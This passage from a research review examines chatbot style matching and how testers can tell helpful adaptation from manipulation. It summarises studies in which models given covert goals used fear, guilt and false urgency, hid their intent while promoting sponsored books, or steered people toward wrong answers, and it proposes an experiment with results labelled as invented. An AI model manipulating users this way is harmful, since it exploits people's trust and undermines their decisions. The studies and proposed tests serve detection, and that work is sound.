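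The division isn't perfect, since a slang word is sometimes the clearest one available. A cap would also only reduce the possible gain from ingratiation, not remove the incentive. If half as much slang brought the warranty chatbot one extra sale in 100 instead of two, training that rewarded sales would still push it to use all the slang it was allowed. There is little evidence about how low the cap would have to be.

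The limit might also depend on the task. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) responds to research on warm models by examining when warmth is appropriate. It tests training data in which the tone is direct, firm, professional or warm depending on the subject. A chatbot could be warm about a bereavement and plain about a dose of medicine, but someone who has just lost a parent may ask about both in one message.

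### Letting users see and set the style

Another option is to stop the chatbot from adapting covertly. Gârbacea proposes that users should be able to view, correct and delete the preferences a system has learned about them, and that their settings should override what it infers. When it's unclear whether someone wants detail, the system should ask. She considers style, tone, length, register and adjustment to expertise suitable for personalization, but would keep factual accuracy and safety-critical information the same for everyone. The results on smoking advice suggest that adjusting length and adapting to expertise need more caution, because models leave out facts when they do so.

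In the loan example, the reply might appear below the line "Using casual language because you do", with a button to change the style. The user would then know about the adaptation and could compare the two versions. A company might lose little by giving up covert matching, since it did not make people more satisfied in the companion-chatbot experiment.

Even when users can see a chatbot's style, it can still influence them by making them like the chatbot. Someone who chooses a chatbot that sounds like a best friend may trust it as one, and some of the Reddit users who discussed ChatGPT's flattery said they wanted it. Letting users choose the style doesn't keep the answers accurate either. Ibrahim and colleagues caused models to make errors just by instructing them to be warm, and selecting a warm voice may give a model much the same instruction. Developers would have to check the substance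 of the answers under every style they offer.

Most people leave settings alone, so the default style matters more than the other options. A company could choose a chummy default because it increases sales, and point out that anyone can turn it off. Being able to change the style protects users only if the company doesn't choose the default for its effect on sales.

### Dialect and disability

Both limits could hurt people who depend on adaptation. Someone with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, may need one short instruction at a time. An autistic user may want literal wording without hints. A cap that kept sentence length or directness close to the chatbot's usual style would make the information harder for them to use, even if every fact were there.

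The people who most need a simpler style may have the most trouble using a settings menu, and the menu could push them to disclose a diagnosis. Offering choices such as "one step at a time" would avoid that disclosure, and the chatbot could suggest them in the conversation when someone seems to be struggling. If the person can't easily answer, the chatbot should simplify first and make the change easy to undo, since a wrong guess about sentence length does little harm as long as the facts stay the same.

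A chatbot should understand a speaker of Jamaican Patois as well as it understands anyone else, and a cap on its replies need not interfere with that. But I would have it give its full answer in plain standard English unless the user asks for Patois or accepts an offer of it. Some speakers would find a reply in Patois clearer or more welcoming, while others would hear the mockery that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found in Claude's refusals.

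## How could a tester tell helpful adaptation from exploitation?

A chatbot can give two borrowers the same facts about a loan and still win one of them over by sounding like a friend. Testers can't detect this by reading the replies, because the difference is in how the borrower responds. They can measure what a model does, such as how often it flatters or frightens people, and what happens to the people who talk to it, such as whether they change their minds or spend money.

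Measuring a model's behaviour costs less than measuring its effects on people, and a developer can do it before release. But a model may flatter constantly without persuading anybody, or persuade people through a style that no checklist mentions. Measuring effects requires human participants, and finding that someone changed their mind doesn't by itself show whether the model helped or exploited them.

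### Counting tactics and measuring their effects

Google DeepMind researchers measured both in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They ran nine studies with 10,101 people, with one study for each combination of three subjects (public policy, investment and health) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India).

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They might say whether the police should be allowed to use live facial recognition, or divide an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

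- Explicit steering: the participant talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- Covert goal only: Gemini had a goal of the same kind, but its instructions told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- Control: the participant read cards whose arguments favoured one side, and did not talk to a model.

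Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by donating part of their bonus to a campaign, investing it in a fund or giving it up for a trial of a food supplement. Participants didn't know that the campaigns, funds and supplements were fictitious.

Another model checked Gemini's replies about public policy for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, casting doubt on people's surroundings, casting doubt on their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a covert goal. These rates are approximate because the checker was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set with many borderline ones. When simulated people replaced the participants, the rates more than doubled, to 64.5% and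 22.3%, so a tester who relied on simulations would have overestimated how often Gemini used these tactics with real people.

The table shows the share of people with each outcome. A view counted as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, and as reversed if it crossed the midpoint.

| | Explicit steering | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
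| Policy: view strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: view reversed | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Investment: view strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Investment: view reversed | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Investment: invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: view strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: view reversed | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

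More tactics did not reliably mean more influence. In the policy conversations, explicit steering more than tripled the share of replies with a tactic, but no outcome differed significantly between the two groups that talked to Gemini. Explicit steering did change more views about health, but the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they can't say whether extra tactics were the reason.

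Appeals to guilt or fear may even have backfired. People were less likely to move toward Gemini's position in conversations where it used them, and more likely to when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

Gemini seemed most influential on investment, partly because the investment cards strengthened the views of only 17% of their readers, compared with 58% for the health cards. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in five of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to act, although their views strengthened less often. But these comparisons pooled people who had talked to Gemini with people who had read cards. They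 may reflect how readily people in each country take up such offers, and provide little evidence of how easily a model sways them.

None of the study's eight tactics is style matching, so a model could copy every user's slang and still score zero. The researchers also didn't test what participants had understood, and reasonable people could have chosen either fund or either supplement. The results therefore can't show whether a participant who switched to the risky fund was helped or exploited.

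### Predicting who will change their mind

If a program could read a transcript and predict its effect, testers would need fewer trials. Shen and colleagues tested this idea. Their 1,035 participants each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. The six conditions varied whether GPT-4o had a harmful hidden aim, a benign one or none, and whether it had a profile of the participant. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed a related statement, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

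A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that someone moved towards the harmful belief. Shen and colleagues applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation, but these barely predicted whose beliefs had moved. Of the nine scores the methods produced, only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly related to the size of the change (a correlation of 0.14).

Asking a language model to predict the new rating worked better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46 for four models, but the predictions were still off by 14.3 to 16.6 points on average. Participants' ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, so guessing that no rating would change would have been about as accurate as most of the models. The correlations were lowest, at 0.18 to 0.34, when GPT-4o had a profile and a benign aim, the condition closest to helpful adaptation. Such predictions can't replace a trial, but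 they might help a tester choose which conversations to read first.

### Do people notice?

Most people don't seem to notice when a chatbot tries to sway them, so asking users about it would be a simpler test but an unreliable one. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. When a search engine put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot had instructions to promote them, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% said they had noticed any bias. When it also had instructions to hide its intent, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and 14.6% noticed bias.

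Much of this persuasion came from the substance of what the chatbots said, since they attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. A warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book only to 55.5%, which was not a significant drop. By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. Perhaps a label on a book doesn't make clear enough why the chatbot is praising it.

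People may find even a manipulative chatbot helpful. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, by Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), about 87% of people who discussed a financial decision with a manipulative chatbot called it helpful, as did 86% of those who discussed an emotional one. Without being asked, 13% of the financial group and 8% of the emotional group mentioned ulterior motives. Giving the chatbot psychological strategies raised these figures to 29% and 10%. Manipulation therefore seems harder to spot in emotional conversations, where a warm and familiar manner is also least surprising.

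Style matching may be harder still to notice, since Brandt and Wang's participants rated the fixed style as the more adaptive one.

Self-reports also include false alarms. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 29.5% of people who had seen no AI label remembered seeing one. A tester who asks about influence therefore needs a comparison group that nobody tried to influence. Someone can also spot a tactic and still go along with it, so it helps to measure the two separately. *AI Watchdog* (2026) separately records whether people flag a suspicious message, whether they choose the option it promotes, and whether they later think the chatbot was manipulative.

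### Crossing style with the quality of the advice

A better test would compare how people respond to sound and unsound advice. If a matched style helps people understand, they should accept more of the sound advice and reject more of the unsound advice. If it only makes them like the chatbot, they should accept more of both.

Suppose participants are deciding whether to buy a phone warranty that covers cracked screens but not water damage. The researchers tell a random half of them that they work in an office with stone floors and the rest that they work on a fishing boat. Participants earn a bonus if their choice suits their circumstances. The chatbot gives everyone the same facts, mentions the exclusion once, and recommends the warranty. This advice is sound for the office workers but not for the fishing crew.

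Within each half, the chatbot matches either the participant's own style or that of another participant chosen at random. Both groups get equally casual replies on average, so any difference between the groups should come from the match itself. A paired check of the transcripts can confirm that the substance stayed the same.

The chatbot has to say that the warranty excludes water damage. If it said that water damage was covered, the fishing crew members who understood it best would be the most misled, and a style that helped them understand would look exploitative.

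After participants decide, they say how much they trust the chatbot and then take a comprehension test. The decision has to come first because the test would alert people to the exclusion.

Here are some invented results:

| | Accept sound advice | Accept unsound advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched style | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Matched style that only helps understanding | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
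| Matched style that only increases liking | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Matched style that does both | 75% | 45% | 30 points |

The interaction to test is the change in that gap:

(matched − unmatched, for sound advice) − (matched − unmatched, for unsound advice)

The difference between the change in acceptance of sound advice and the change for unsound advice is 20 points for the style that only helps understanding and zero for the style that only increases liking. As a rough model, suppose better understanding raises acceptance of sound advice by c points and lowers acceptance of unsound advice by c points, while liking raises both by l points. Style matching then changes acceptance by l + c for sound advice and l − c for unsound advice. In the last row of the table, those changes are 15 and 5, so c is 5 and l is 10.

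That row also shows why a positive interaction isn't enough. The interaction is 10 points because understanding improved, yet five more people in every 100 on the fishing boat bought a useless warranty. So a tester should also require that acceptance of unsound advice does not rise.

The other two measures help explain the result. Better answers about the exclusion would support comprehension as the explanation. If trust rose as much among the fishing crew as among the office workers and the answers didn't improve, liking would be the more likely explanation. But the researchers can't assign understanding or trust at random, so the decisions are stronger evidence.

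### An existing experiment with sound and unsound advice

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly structured experiment that compared persuaders instead of styles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade tried to talk quiz takers into the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others.

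| | Claude | Paid human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice towards the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points |
| Followed advice towards the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points |

People followed Claude's advice more often than human persuaders' advice, whether the advice was good or bad, and Claude's advantage was about 7 points smaller for good advice. This could be a sign of exploitation, but it could also arise because people already followed 85% of the humans' good advice, which left Claude little room to improve. A trial of style should avoid this problem by using decisions where people initially accept about 50% of the advice. Claude also wrote about 70 words for every 14 a human wrote, so the experiment can't show the effect of a matched style.

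### How many people it would take

Interactions require large samples because they are differences between differences. Salvi and colleagues planned for 400 people per group to detect a difference of about 10 points between two groups. At the usual 5% significance threshold, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point interaction would require about 730 people in each of the four groups, or 2,900 in all. A 20-point interaction would need about 700 people in total and a 5-point one about 12,000. Style matching has had small effects in most experiments, so 12,000 may be the most realistic figure.

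Showing that a style is safe also takes many participants. If a small trial shows no significant rise in how often people accept unsound advice, it may have been too small to detect one. To have a good chance of ruling out a rise of 3 points, a tester would need about 3,300 people in each of the two groups that receive unsound advice.

Giving each participant several decisions would reduce these numbers, but people learn from one decision to the next. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers answered ten questions each, and their compliance with Claude's wrong advice fell by about 1.6 points per question, while their compliance with its correct advice did not fall significantly. The first decision therefore gives the cleanest comparison, and the later ones show how quickly people become wary.

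### Giving people bad advice on purpose

The trial deliberately misleads some participants, which limits the decisions researchers can ask them to make. Shen and colleagues avoided extreme or illegal harms, obtained approval from an ethics board and told participants about the hidden aim afterwards. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which builds on their work, warns researchers to avoid probes that could do users long-term harm. In the warranty trial, the worst outcome would be a lost bonus, and the researchers could pay everyone in full at the end.

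Explaining a test to participants afterwards may not undo its influence on them. Salvi and colleagues let participants keep their e-book or take a dollar instead, then offered the choice again after revealing which books were sponsored. In the groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade people, the share keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points. Some who kept it may have liked the book. Still, researchers shouldn't test advice about medicines or debt on the assumption that an explanation afterwards will undo any harm.

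### Weeks instead of minutes

A single session can overstate how much a chatbot influences people in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot to use for several months. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36.

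One reason is that the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. That limit wouldn't apply to style, which is present in every reply. The group also became slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them (by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations), although they trusted it about as much as the others. A matched style might build trust over the same period without raising a subject that could make people suspicious.

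A five-day trial of personalized chatbots by Akbulut and colleagues suggests a possible way to measure this. At the end, participants had to propose new uses for a household object, and an AI offered them both plausible and impossible ideas. People whose chatbot had remembered earlier conversations accepted, on average, about half a plausible idea more than the control group, but not significantly more impossible ones. This resembles helpful adaptation, but the evidence is weak because chance could explain the difference between the two effects.

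A longer version of the warranty trial could have people use a matched or an unmatched chatbot for two months, then switch everyone to the same neutral style for the final decision. If people who had used the matched chatbot still accepted more unsound advice than the others, the likely cause would be the trust it had built up.

### The few people an average hides

Even a large trial can miss severe harm to a few people. Suppose matching makes 2% of participants 49 percentage points more likely to accept unsound advice and everyone else 1 point less likely. The average change is then 0.02 × 49 − 0.98 × 1 = 0. A group of 3,300 would include about 66 of the people harmed, easily enough to detect such a large effect if the tester knew who they were.

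Testers could measure traits that might matter beforehand, such as loneliness, reliance on chatbots or difficulty with formal English, and recruit extra people who have them. They could also use half the data to predict who is most affected and check the prediction on the other half. Either method could miss the right trait, because a model can learn to use an arbitrary cue, as the therapy chatbot did with favourite colour.

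When recruiting for their trial, Salvi and colleagues accepted only people whose first language was English and excluded anyone who failed an attention check. Such rules give cleaner data, but they also shut out many people who struggle with unfamiliar wording.
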